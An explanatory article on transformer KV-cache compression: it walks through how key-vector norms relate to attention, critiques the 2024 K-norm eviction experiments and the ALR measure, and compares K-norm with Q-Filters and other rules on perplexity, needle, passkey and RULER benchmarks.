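# Key and value vector norms in the attention cache as signs of which tokens a transformer relies on

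## How the attention cache works and what a vector norm measures

A transformer language model, the kind behind current chatbots, writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the earlier tokens to choose the next one, through an operation called attention. For every token it has read, the model stores two vectors, which are lists of numbers. The key helps determine how much weight the token gets when the model processes later tokens, and the value holds the information those later tokens receive. These vectors make up the KV cache, which can fill tens of gigabytes for a long document, so engineers look for entries to discard.

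Devoto, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple and Effective L2 Norm-Based Strategy for KV Cache Compression*, reported that the tokens whose key vectors have the smallest norms (geometric lengths) tend to receive the most attention. If this held generally, one could find the parts of a text that a model relies on by measuring the stored keys, before anyone had asked a question about the text.

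### From tokens to attention weights

A transformer is a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates a running vector x for every token and contains multiple attention heads, which operate in parallel. In each head, three learned matrices turn x into a query q, a key k and a value v. A token uses its query to gather information from the keys and values of the tokens it can access. Since each head has its own matrices, the same word has a different key in every layer and head, so it has no single key norm.

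Given a query and n cached tokens, the head computes an attention logit for each token i, where d is the number of entries in a key (128 in many models):

sᵢ = q·kᵢ / √d

The dot product q·kᵢ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. A function called the softmax then converts the logits into attention weights, and the head's output o is the weighted average of the values:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

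o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always sum to one, so a token can lose weight merely because another token's logit went up.

### One decoding step, the cache and eviction

Generation starts with prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once and fills the cache. In decoding, it then adds one token per step. Suppose the cache holds 1,000 tokens and the model has just produced token 1,001. In each layer, the model computes that token's query, key and value, appends the key and value to the cache, compares the query with all 1,001 keys, and uses the resulting weights to average the values. It then combines the outputs of the heads and passes the result to the next layer. After the last layer, it turns the final vector into probabilities for token 1,002. The model discards the query because later steps don't need it, but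 it keeps the key and value. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) describes the cache as "write-once per token and read-forever". Without a cache, the model would have to recompute every old key and value at every step.

The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. In Singh's formula, its size in bytes is twice the product of the number of layers, key-value heads, entries per vector, tokens and bytes per number, because the cache stores both keys and values. For Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model from Meta, that gives 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token. A text of 128,000 tokens needs 42 GB, on top of 140 GB for the model.

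The 8 in that product is the number of key-value heads in each layer of Llama-3-70B, which has 64 query heads per layer. Most current models likewise share each key head and value head among a group of query heads, an arrangement that *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) named grouped-query attention. In Llama-3-70B, each cached key is therefore compared with eight different queries at every step. Its length is the same for all eight, but it forms a separate angle with each, and removing it makes it unavailable to all eight heads. Some newer hybrid models reduce the cache further by letting it grow with the text in only a minority of layers. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) includes two of them, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, and results about removing entries from these models concern only those layers.

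Eviction permanently removes a token's key and value from the cache of a head or layer. An eviction rule scores the entries and keeps the best ones up to some budget. *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving*, a survey by Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), lists rules based on recency, on accumulated attention, on attention combined with the size of the value, and on key norm alone. It also separates rules that evict once, during or after prefill, from rules that keep evicting while the model generates. For short contexts, *Learning to Evict from Key-Value Cache* (Moschella, Manduchi and Sener, 2026) evicts once, cutting the cache to its target size after the model processes the context and before it answers.

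It matters for interpreting such tests that entries are evicted before the queries of the answer exist and cannot be recovered afterward. It also matters that eviction is usually done separately for each head, so a token can be removed from one head's cache but kept in another's. The softmax then runs over only the remaining entries, whose weights increase so that they still sum to one. Key norm appealed to engineers partly because it can be computed without attention weights, which fast implementations such as FlashAttention never write out in full.

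### Length and angle

The L2 norm of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For k = (2, −1, 2) the squares are 4, 1 and 4, which add up to 9, so |k| = 3. Doubling every entry gives (4, −2, 4), a vector of length 6 that points in the same direction. (The L1 norm, which some rules apply to values, adds the absolute entries instead: 5 for the original vector.)

Real keys are longer. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) puts typical upper limits for key and query norms at around 15 to 20 when d is 128. There is no universal threshold for a short key, so a key can only be called short relative to others in the same head or layer. In a 128-token run of Qwen2.5-7B, *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (2026) found that key norms varied widely within each layer and that their median rose substantially with depth.

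The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle θ between them, so the attention logit splits into separate factors:

s = |q| |k| cos θ / √d

The cosine is 1 when query and key point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* that a longer query scales all of its logits together, which concentrates its attention without changing the ranking of the tokens. A longer key scales the logits that one token gets from every query. Because lengths are never negative, the sign of a logit depends only on the angle between query and key.

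For example, suppose d = 128, a query has length 16, and two keys point in the same direction, one with length 8 and the other with length 16.

| Cosine | Logit of the short key | Logit of the long key | Which key gets more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 2.26 | the long key, by a factor of 3.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| −0.1 | −1.13 | −2.26 | the short key, by a factor of 3.1 |

If two keys have the same cosine with the query, the longer key gets the higher attention score when that cosine is positive and the lower score when it is negative. The formula alone therefore doesn't imply that short keys or long keys generally attract more attention.

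Keys with higher norms are usually expected to receive more attention. In *QUEST* (2026), Govindarajan and colleagues state that queries are more likely to attend to these keys if query directions are spread evenly. This is correct because the exponential in the softmax raises a key's weight more for a large positive logit than it lowers it for an equally large negative one. *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* omits the condition and claims that a higher norm increases a key's weight for any query not orthogonal to it, which is false in the case shown in the bottom row of the table.

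Trained models also don't spread their queries evenly. Chen and colleagues compared the average query with the average key in four layers of each of several models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between them was between −0.58 and −0.73, so the average query points well away from the average key. In Qwen3 8B, it was between −0.15 and 0.07. One has to measure a model to know which row of the table describes it.

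A key's norm carries information that models use, at least in ordinary attention. Tao and colleagues took small models of 190 million parameters and swapped key norms between tokens at the same position in different texts, leaving each key's direction unchanged. The swap raised prediction loss by 0.188 in the ordinary model, but by only 0.00012 in a model with QK normalisation, which rescales queries and keys to a standard size before comparing them. The experiment doesn't show whether keys with small or large norms receive more attention.

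Rotary position encoding, which many models use to mark word order, does not change the key norm. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, and *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) still lists it among the default choices. The encoding divides each query and key into pairs of entries and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Rotating a pair preserves its length. For example, a quarter turn takes (3, 4) to (−4, 3), and both have length 5. The rotation does change θ, the angle between the query and the key, which now depends on the distance between the two tokens as well as on their content.

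### The tests

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens, and lower is better. Devoto and colleagues computed it on Wikipedia text, letting the cache grow to a set length before they began evicting entries. Perplexity is a weak test of memory because the last few sentences are often enough to predict the next word.

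In a retrieval test, the model must recall one particular fact. Mohtashami and Jaggi used a test called passkey retrieval in *Landmark Attention* (2023). The prompt begins with a warning that important information is hidden in irrelevant text, followed by repeated filler such as "The grass is green. The sky is blue." At a random point in the filler comes "The pass key is 48213. Remember it." and then the number once more. After further filler, the prompt ends with "What is the pass key?" and the opening words of the reply. The number is chosen at random between 1 and 50,000, and the model passes if the first integer in its next 100 tokens is correct. The filler is so repetitive that a cache can drop most of it without losing anything needed to answer the question.

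The needle-in-a-haystack test, which Kamradt devised in 2023, hides a sentence (the "needle") in real prose, often essays by Paul Graham. Kamradt's needle was a remark about San Francisco. In a common later template, from *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the needle is "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", and the prompt ends with a request for the special magic number for long-context.

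RULER is a suite of 13 synthetic tasks of adjustable length. *Draft-based Approximate Inference for LLMs* (2025) groups them into eight needle, two aggregation, two question-answering and one tracing task. A harder needle prompt adds a second magic number for "large-model" as a decoy and still asks only for the number for "long-context". The tracing prompt scatters lines such as "VAR X1 = 12345" and "VAR X2 = X1" through noise and asks for every variable that holds 12345, so losing one line can break the chain of assignments. An aggregation prompt gives a long list of words and asks for the ten most common, so no single entry contains the answer. Scoring checks whether the expected strings appear in the output.

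LongBench is closer to ordinary use. It covers questions about one or several documents, summarization, learning from examples in the prompt, and code. A typical item is a long document with a question about it, and Hsieh and colleagues give the average length as about 8,000 tokens. *Predicting Future Utility* (2026) treats the two suites as complements, with RULER providing controlled stress and LongBench realistic variety. Hsieh and colleagues warn, however, that a model can sometimes answer realistic tasks like these from what it learned in training. In that case, a correct answer after eviction proves little about the cache.

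### What "relies on" can mean

In the weakest sense, a model relies on a token if the token's attention weight a is large. Devoto and colleagues compared key norms with this weight. But the weight depends on the query as well as the token, so a ranking of tokens depends on which queries are used. The tokens that matter while a model reads a prompt only partly overlap with those that matter while it replies. Bilal and colleagues cut the cache of Mistral-7B to a budget of 128 entries. The model averaged 35.87 on LongBench when they ranked tokens using queries from the end of the prompt, and 39.81 when they used queries from a short trial answer that the model wrote and then discarded.

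A stronger sense is that the token changes the head's output. Bilal and colleagues derive the size of the change. If one deletes token i and the remaining weights rescale to sum to one, the old output minus the new one is

aᵢ / (1 − aᵢ) × (vᵢ − o)

The first factor grows with the attention weight, from 0.25 at a weight of 0.2 to 9 at a weight of 0.9. The second is the gap between the token's value and the average the head was already producing. A token with a fifth of the attention can be removed without changing the output if its value equals that average, so attention weight alone doesn't determine the effect of removing a token. The same algebra applies to removing many tokens at once, if a stands for their combined weight and v for their weighted average value. Large but opposite contributions can then cancel, and the effect of evicting half a cache is not the sum of the effects of evicting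 each entry.

The strongest claim is that the token changes the answer. Removing a token can shift a head's output without changing the answer, because that output is one contribution among hundreds or thousands, later layers may be unaffected by the shift or compensate for it, and later tokens may have absorbed the missing content during prefill. Retrieval scores directly measure whether the answer changed, but not how the change came about. *Make Each Token Count* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that irrelevant tokens in a long context dilute the attention that useful evidence would otherwise get, so well-chosen evictions can improve what a model writes. Such a distracting token receives attention and alters the output, but the model answers better without it.

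## The 2024 experiment that removed high-norm, low-norm and random entries

In a paper presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2024, Devoto and colleagues looked for a way to shrink the cache without computing attention weights. They first compared the norm of each cached key with the attention its token received. They then evicted entries by norm and checked whether the models could still predict text and answer questions, which is a more direct test of what a model needs.

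### Short keys and high attention in Llama-2-7B

Devoto and colleagues began by giving Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, short texts such as "An embarrassingly simple way. To compress the kv cache". For several heads in layer 9, they plotted each token's attention alongside the norm of its key. The tokens with high attention, including the marker that opens every text and the full stop, had keys with much lower norms than the other tokens. They report similar patterns in most layers and for a wide range of inputs.

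Both tokens carry little meaning and are typical attention sinks, which draw a large share of a head's attention regardless of what they mean. These plots therefore don't show whether low-norm keys also mark tokens with useful content.

The link between low key norms and high attention was surprising because earlier work on image models had connected large norms with important information. That work, however, measured the hidden states passed between layers, not the keys. Devoto and colleagues believed they were the first to report the link.

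### Attention loss and the ALR measure

Plots of a few heads can't show how strong the pattern is across all 1,024 heads of the model. Devoto and colleagues therefore calculated how much attention each head would lose if one evicted its entries by norm. They defined attention loss as the sum of the attention weights of the evicted entries. If Dₘ is the set of m entries that one removes from a head, and aₚ is the attention weight of the token at position p, then

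L(m) = Σ aₚ, summed over all p in Dₘ

For any given m, the loss is smallest if one removes the m tokens with the least attention. An eviction rule can't do this in practice, because the weights depend on a query that the model has not yet computed. Researchers can work it out afterward, though, and Devoto and colleagues used this smallest loss, L_ref(m), as their reference. They then added up the excess over it for every possible number of removals:

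ALR = Σ [L(m) − L_ref(m)], summed over m from 1 to n

The name is short for attention loss with the ideal loss as reference. Liu, O'Halloran and colleagues (2024) reused the measure in *HashEvict* but expanded the letters as "attention loss ratio", which is misleading because the measure contains no ratio.

For example, a head might have four cached tokens. Token A has an attention weight of 0.6 and a key norm of 3, B has 0.25 and 9, C has 0.1 and 7, and D has 0.05 and 10. Evicting the tokens with the longest keys first gives the order D, B, C, A. Evicting the least attended tokens first gives D, C, B, A.

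| Entries removed | Loss when evicting by norm | Smallest possible loss | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 (D) | 0.05 (D) | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 (D, B) | 0.15 (D, C) | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.40 (D, B, C) | 0.40 (D, C, B) | 0 |
| 4 | 1.00 (all) | 1.00 (all) | 0 |

The ALR is 0.15, and all of it comes from removing B before C. The worst possible order, which starts with A and ends with D, would give 1.80.

ALR isn't a correlation coefficient, although Devoto and colleagues read a low ALR as a high correlation between norm and attention. It has no fixed upper limit, grows with the number of tokens, and depends on how evenly a head spreads its attention. If the weights in the example were 0.97, 0.015, 0.01 and 0.005, with the same norms, evicting by norm would still remove B before C, and the rank correlation between norm and attention would still be −0.8, but the ALR would fall from 0.15 to 0.005. If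 all four weights were equal, the ALR would be zero for any order. A low value can therefore mean that norm ranks all the tokens well, or only that it picks out the one or two tokens that receive nearly all the head's attention.

The values for Llama-2-7B are averages over 1,024 Wikipedia passages, each 1,024 tokens long. Dividing an ALR by 1,024 gives the average excess loss across all the shares of entries removed. The color scale on the paper's map of heads is marked from 100 to 500, which corresponds to a range from about a tenth to about half of a head's attention. If a head gave all its attention to one of the 1,024 tokens, evicting entries in random order would produce an ALR of about 512 on average, and the random figure is lower for heads that spread their attention more widely. Key norm is therefore practically useless as a guide to attention in any head with an ALR near 500.

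ALR is relatively high for heads in the first two layers and in some middle layers around the twelfth. Devoto and colleagues found much the same pattern in two versions of the model for longer texts. In head 0 of the first layer, evicting by norm loses far more attention than evicting in the ideal order. In head 10 of layer 7, the loss stays at about 0.01 or less for nearly every share of entries removed, up to 99%. At that point only about ten of the 1,024 entries are left, so those ten must receive around 99% of the attention. The low ALR in this head mostly reflects success at finding a few dominant tokens.

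### Later measurements of the same link

Liu and colleagues, who had proposed a competing eviction method, repeated the calculation on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and also found very low ALR values for evicting by norm. They left the first token, the most likely sink, out of their plots of several eighth-layer heads and still reported a strong correlation between low-norm keys and attention, so the link in those heads doesn't depend on that token alone. Their version of the measure is biased toward early tokens because it averages the attention a token receives over every position in the prompt, including earlier positions that cannot attend to it. A token near the end gets a low average partly because few tokens come after it.

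Liu and colleagues also measured attention loss directly on prompts from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. With half the cache removed, evicting the highest-norm keys lost 3.4% of the attention, while H2O, a rule that keeps the tokens that have accumulated the most attention, lost 1.4%. Removing half of a cache purely at random would lose 50% on average. Part of the low loss from evicting high-norm keys probably comes from always keeping the first four tokens of the prompt and the ten most recent ones, which tend to attract a lot of attention.

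A low attention loss also doesn't guarantee good answers. Scissorhands, another rule based on accumulated attention, lost more attention than evicting by norm did (4.5%). Yet with half the cache removed, GPT-4o rated Scissorhands' GSM8K answers as more similar to the correct ones, with an average of 3.6 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 2.2 for evicting by norm.

The following year, Godey, Devoto and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation directly in *Q-Filters*, which all four of the 2024 authors co-wrote. They computed the rank correlation between key norm and attention for the heads of Llama-3.2-1B. For each token, they averaged attention only over the positions that could attend to it, which removes the bias toward early tokens. Another score, which uses a key's direction as well as its norm, correlated noticeably better with attention in most heads. They named the 2024 rule K-norm.

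### Three ways of removing entries

If a model relies on the tokens with short keys, removing them should hurt its performance more than removing others. Devoto and colleagues compared three rules that leave the same number of entries in the cache. Low-norm retention keeps the shortest keys and evicts the longest, and high-norm retention does the reverse. The third rule keeps a random selection, which shows how much performance drops when that many entries are removed regardless of norm. Without this baseline, good results from low-norm retention could mean either that it keeps the entries the model needs or that the model can lose that many entries of any kind with little harm.

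The first test measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, averaged over 50 samples, for Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma. In the main comparison, eviction began once the cache reached 2,000 entries. The share removed therefore rises with the length of the text, from zero at 2,000 tokens to 50% at 4,000 and 75% at 8,000. Devoto and colleagues report that keeping low-norm entries left perplexity unharmed with up to 50% removed. Removing entries at random raised perplexity, and keeping high-norm entries raised it more. Perplexity also rose once a text exceeded the length on which a model had been trained, which is 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B. For that model, the 2,000-entry cap is therefore a poor test of removing more than 50%.

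The result for high-norm retention is more informative because removing the lowest-norm keys did more damage than removing random ones, even on this weak test of memory. Some of those low-norm entries must therefore matter for ordinary prediction, not only for recalling a distant fact.

Devoto and colleagues also compared low-norm retention with a reduced form of FastGen, a method that normally uses each head's attention to choose which kinds of token that head keeps. Their version didn't use attention weights and kept only recent tokens, punctuation and special tokens. On Llama-3-8B, low-norm retention had lower perplexity with up to 50% of entries removed. Since punctuation and special tokens include many typical sinks, this suggests that low-norm retention also preserves other useful tokens, although the full version of FastGen might have done better.

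The retrieval tests used Llama-2-7b-80k, a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained further on texts of up to 80,000 tokens. In the needle test, Devoto and colleagues hid the fact at ten depths in texts of thirteen lengths, from 1,000 to about 40,000 tokens. When the low-norm entries were kept, the model scored 100% with 20% of the cache removed, 99.7% with 30% and 99% with 50%. Keeping the high-norm entries instead brought accuracy close to zero. Random removal gave results between the two, but as more of the cache was removed, accuracy dropped much faster than it did when the low-norm entries were kept.

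The passkey test gave an even larger contrast. With the passkey at positions up to about 30,000, Llama-2-7b-80k still found every number after low-norm retention had removed 90% of the entries. High-norm retention again brought accuracy down to near zero. A guess has only a one in 50,000 chance of being correct, so a perfect score shows that the number survived somewhere in the cache. But the repetitive filler makes this test easy, and accuracy on the needle test, which uses varied prose, had already dropped slightly with 50% of the entries removed.

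To check whether the results depended on one model, Devoto and colleagues repeated both retrieval tests with Llama-2-7b-longlora-32k, another long-text version of Llama-2-7B. It was much worse than Llama-2-7b-80k at finding needles, scoring 63.9% with its full cache. Three of the thirteen text lengths exceeded the 32,000 tokens its developers had tuned it for, which may account for some of the failures. Under low-norm retention, it scored slightly higher than with the full cache when 10% was removed, and 61.6% when 30% was removed. In the passkey test, it remained perfect with 80% removed and did slightly worse at 90%. When the researchers kept only the high-norm keys, it failed to produce correct answers, as Llama-2-7b-80k had. Because both models derive from Llama-2-7B, this is only a limited test of whether other model families behave the same way.

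The researchers also tested more realistic material, using five datasets from LongBench: questions about stories (NarrativeQA), questions about research papers (Qasper), two sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages (HotpotQA and 2WikiMQA), and summaries of meetings (QMSum). They ran these on Llama-2-7b-80k and Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama-3.1-8B, they describe a small drop in accuracy when low-norm retention removed half the cache, and almost zero accuracy under high-norm retention. In the paper's passage on LongBench, "compressing KV cache with low L2 norm" means keeping the low-norm keys, but a similar phrase in an appendix means removing them.

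High-norm retention scored almost zero on LongBench, which is lower than one would expect if it had only deleted the relevant passages. Even without them, a model can sometimes answer from its training, and the scoring gives credit for partly correct wording. More likely, the model could no longer write usable answers at all, as the damage to perplexity also suggests. The near-zero retrieval scores may therefore reflect a general breakdown, perhaps from losing the attention sinks, as much as the loss of the needle itself. Yadla's *Norm-Guided KV-Cache Eviction for Memory-Efficient Reasoning* has since proposed keeping the high-norm keys, but combines them with the most recent tokens.

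The model answers correctly far more often when the low-norm entries are kept than when the same number of entries is kept at random. This comparison is stronger evidence that, at least in the models tested, a key's norm carries information about whether retrieval needs it. It doesn't show that the needle itself has low-norm keys, because random removal also deletes some sinks, and that alone might hurt retrieval. A fourth condition that always kept the sinks and removed other entries at random would have helped to separate the two explanations.

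The figure of 99% at half the cache did not hold on a harder test. Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a RULER needle task that places several keys in a prompt of 4,000 tokens. Recall under low-norm retention fell sharply once they cut the cache to 50% or less. It fell similarly under their own method, which evicts keys that point away from the current query. On RULER's common-words task, neither method lost much until only 30% of the cache remained. Decoys probably explain some of the difference between the two needle results, but the studies also used different models and eviction procedures, so one can't attribute the difference to any single cause.

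### The two layers that stayed intact

For all of the main removal results, Devoto and colleagues left the caches of the first two layers complete, because the link between norm and attention was weak there. They also tried leaving only the first layer complete, the first three, or the first two plus layer 12.

For perplexity, the choice hardly mattered. Differences became clear only when they shrank the cache to 1,000 entries. In the retrieval tests, sparing the second layer mattered a great deal, as the needle scores under low-norm retention show:

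| Model | Share removed | Layers left complete | Needle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-80k | 30% | First two | 99.7% |
| Llama-2-7b-80k | 30% | First only | 87.6% |
| Llama-2-7b-longlora-32k | 30% | First two | 61.6% |
| Llama-2-7b-longlora-32k | 30% | First only | 48.0% |

Evicting entries from one more of the 32 layers thus lowered each model's score by more than 12 percentage points. Exempting three layers from eviction was no better than exempting two.

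Low-norm retention may fail in the second layer because norm is a poor guide to attention there, which would be consistent with it succeeding elsewhere because norm is a good guide. Alternatively, the second layer may be unusually sensitive to any loss, since early layers combine neighboring tokens into larger units and every later layer depends on their output. One could separate the two explanations by evicting random entries from the second layer alone and checking whether accuracy fell by a similar amount, but Devoto and colleagues don't report such a run.

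When the researchers spared only the first layer in the passkey test, accuracy fell as they removed more entries and then recovered as they removed still more. The paper contains no explanation for this odd U-shaped curve. Since the model sometimes did better with fewer entries, the score isn't a simple measure of how much information is left in the cache.

The labels on the detailed results suggest that the percentages apply only to the 30 layers from which the researchers evicted entries, not to the two exempt layers. If so, removing 50% shrinks the whole cache by about 47%, and removing 90% shrinks it by about 84%.

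The first two layers kept every token of the text, so when the model wrote its answer, they could still attend to the needle and everything around it, whatever the rule had evicted from later layers. The experiment therefore shows that retrieval can work without the high-norm keys of the later layers, but not that the model could do without those tokens altogether. Godey and colleagues also exempted the first two layers in their own needle tests.

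### Zeroing the peaked entries

Devoto and colleagues then examined the keys themselves to find out why those with low norms attract attention. In these keys, most of the 128 entries were close to zero, with a few peaks. For the marker that opens a text, the peaks were at around positions 50, 56 and 120. The researchers suggest that such keys use only a small part of the available space and happen to line up with a direction that many queries share. This alignment would then attract the attention, and the low norm would be a by-product.

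To test this, they set the peaked entries of short keys in Llama-3-8B to zero at the fifth step of generation. They compared the resulting attention patterns in four heads with those produced by zeroing a random entry. Only zeroing the peaks changed the patterns significantly.

The comparison is unfair because zeroing the peaked entries changes the key much more than zeroing a small entry does. Suppose a key has three entries of size 2 and 125 entries of size 0.1, which gives it a norm of about 3.64. Setting the three large entries to zero reduces the norm to 1.12, but setting one of the small ones to zero leaves it at 3.64, to two decimal places. A large difference in attention would therefore follow even if the peaked positions had no special role. A better control would alter other entries of the key by an equally large amount.

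Longer keys have large entries too. In the paper's plots for Llama-3-8B, the keys of ordinary words such as "political" contain values near −10, while the entries for the opening marker stay within a few units of zero. So what distinguishes short keys would have to be where their peaks are, which sign the peaks have, or how small the other entries are.

Still, the test counts against one simple interpretation of the main finding, that short keys attract attention because they are short. Setting entries to zero can only shorten a key, so if that interpretation were right, the altered tokens should have kept their attention or gained more. Devoto and colleagues instead conclude that the peaked entries control attention and that the norm may act as a proxy for how a key uses the space. Their evidence is attention patterns from a few heads, and they do not report how often or by how much attention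 changed.

### The claim in the abstract and its limits

Devoto and colleagues write in the abstract that the rule can shrink the cache by 50% in language modeling and needle tests, and by 90% in passkey retrieval, "without losing accuracy". Their results support this for perplexity and for the passkey test on Llama-2-7b-80k. They nearly support it for the needle test, where accuracy was 99% at a 50% reduction, but the researchers describe performance as unchanged only at 30%. The other model had already lost about two percentage points on needles at 30% and made some mistakes on passkeys at 90%. In that sentence of the abstract, they leave out the small loss on LongBench at 50% and the two layers they didn't compress.

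The gap between 99% and 100% hardly matters to an engineer who wants to save memory, but the claim that the rule is general needs more caution. The authors describe it as applicable to any decoder-only transformer, the standard design for language models that generate text. They acknowledge in their limitations section that they tested only Llama models and Gemma, with at most 8 billion parameters. They also note that the rule works less well in some layers and heads, and planned to study whether to remove a different share of entries from each head.

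The rule is still used for comparison. NVIDIA's *kvpress*, a software library for testing cache compression methods, includes it as KnormPress, alongside a method that scores entries at random. The library's standard procedure compresses a text before the question about it arrives, so that one compressed cache can serve many questions. Its developers warn that including the question during compression would artificially favor methods such as SnapKV, which score entries by the attention they receive from the last queries of the prompt. Key norm gains no such advantage, because a later question doesn't change the norms of keys already in the cache.

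Devoto and colleagues acknowledged one further limitation. They had no comprehensive theory of why the norm of a key should predict attention at all.

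## Why short keys attract attention: length as a stand-in for direction

A logit depends on the lengths of the query and key and the cosine of the angle between them, so a short key can outscore a long one for at least two reasons. If queries and keys usually point in opposing directions, most logits are negative, and a short key's logit is less negative than a long one's. Alternatively, the keys that point toward the queries may happen to be short, in which case they receive attention because of their direction rather than their length. The 2024 experiment compared attention with key lengths but not key directions, so it couldn't distinguish between these explanations. In March 2025, Godey and colleagues proposed a theory based on opposing directions, along with an eviction rule called Q-Filters that uses both direction and length.

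### A common axis for queries and keys

The theory grew out of *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024), which studied how queries and keys change during training. The study used a version of BERT, an older model that analyzes text rather than generating it. It ran 128 passages of Wikipedia text through copies of the model saved at different stages of training, and averaged the queries and the keys in each head. As training went on, the two averages tended to drift along the same line, in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last ones. This alignment is unlikely to be chance, because two unrelated directions in a space of 64 dimensions, the size of a BERT head, are nearly always close to right angles. The drift made dot products larger in magnitude, and attention became more concentrated.

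For models that generate text, Godey and colleagues summarized the pattern in two observations about each head. One is that the queries lean toward a common direction, given by a vector u of length 1, while the keys lean along the same line, either with u or against it:

E[q·u] > 0 and E[k·εu] > 0, where ε is +1 or −1

Here E means the average over many tokens. In the vast majority of heads they found ε = −1, which means that the keys lean away from the queries. The other observation is that the queries have no further lean. For every direction uₘ at right angles to u,

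E[q·uₘ] ≈ 0

They checked both observations with a singular value decomposition, which finds the line along which a set of vectors extends the most, then the next such line at right angles to it, and so on. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first observation held along the first of these lines in every head they tested. In several Llama models, the average of the queries was clearly different from zero only along that first line.

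The second observation is partly true by definition, since the average query has no component at right angles to its own direction, u. But u can be used on a new prompt only if it stays the same from one text to the next, which had to be checked. Godey and colleagues computed u from datasets in different domains and languages, and from models before and after post-training, and found very similar directions.

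### From the common axis to short keys

The step from these observations to a key's average logit takes only a few lines. One first splits the dot product into the part along u and the parts along the other directions:

q·k = (q·u)(k·u) + Σₘ (q·uₘ)(k·uₘ)

Next, one averages over queries while holding the key fixed. The average of each q·uₘ is about zero, so the sum drops out. The average of q·u is a positive number, κ, which is the same for every key in the head. This leaves

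E[q·k] ≈ κ (k·u)

Dividing by √d gives the average logit, so a key's average logit is proportional to its projection on u, which is how far the key extends in the direction of the average query.

The projection equals the key's length times the cosine of its angle with u. In a head where keys lean away from queries, that cosine is usually negative. If one replaces each key's own cosine with the average for the head, c, the result is

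E[s] ≈ −(κ/√d) |c| |k|

If κ/√d is 1 and c is −0.6, for example, each extra unit of length lowers a key's average logit by 0.6. Longer keys therefore score lower, as Devoto and colleagues found. But the last step discards all differences in angle between a head's keys, so it works well only if those keys all point in roughly the same direction.

To see what this loses, take a query with |q|/√d = 1 and two keys at a cosine of −0.5, one of length 2 and the other of length 8. Their logits are −1 and −4, so the short key gets e³, or about 20, times the weight of the long one. At a cosine of +0.5 the order reverses. Now suppose that the cache holds the two keys at −0.5 and a third key of length 8 at right angles to the query:

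| Length | Cosine | Logit | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 8 | −0.5 | −4 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |

If the cache had room for only one entry, low-norm retention would keep the key of length 2 and lose 73% of the attention. If it had room for two, length would not distinguish the two keys of length 8, although one gets over 50 times the weight of the other. Ranking the keys by their projection on the query's direction puts all three in the correct order.

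Another gap in the theory is that it concerns a token's average logit over many queries, while retrieval can depend on a single query. Suppose a needle gets a logit of −4 from nine queries and +6 from the tenth, which asks about it, while a filler word gets −2 from all ten. The needle's average logit is −3, so ranking by average would evict it before the filler word. Yet if these were the only two tokens in the cache, the tenth query would give the needle 99.97% of its attention. The theory explains why short keys get more attention on average, but a fact that someone later asks about may still have a long key.

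### Ranking tokens by projection instead of length

Q-Filters applies the theorem directly. Godey and colleagues run about 20 texts of 2,048 tokens through a model, collect 3,000 queries per head and find the main direction of those queries. When several query heads share a key head, they average the directions. They then evict the keys with the lowest projections onto this direction. Preparing a 70-billion-parameter Llama model took less than three minutes on two graphics processors. After that, the method needs about as much computation per key as measuring its norm and, like the norm rule, doesn't need attention weights. Comparing the two rules therefore shows how much the ranking of tokens improves when it uses a key's angle as well as its length.

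This projection tracked attention better than the norm did in most heads of Llama-3.2-1B. Godey and colleagues show the rank correlations only as a color map, without numbers, so the size of the improvement in a typical head is unclear.

Godey and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on RULER, using prompts of about 4,000 tokens and removing 87.5% of the cache. They compared Q-Filters with K-norm (which keeps keys with low norms), the attention-based SnapKV, and Streaming-LLM, which keeps only the first few tokens and the most recent ones.

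| RULER tasks | K-norm | Streaming-LLM | SnapKV | Q-Filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single needle | 55.9 | 15.7 | 68.7 | 71.1 |
| Needle among decoys (multi-key) | 8.7 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 22.9 |
| Variable tracing | 32.0 | 15.8 | 83.2 | 100 |
| Most common words | 22.9 | 53.8 | 88.7 | 82.5 |
| Question answering | 20.6 | 62.3 | 42.8 | 37.6 |
| Average of all tasks | 31.3 | 31.6 | 50.5 | 56.1 |

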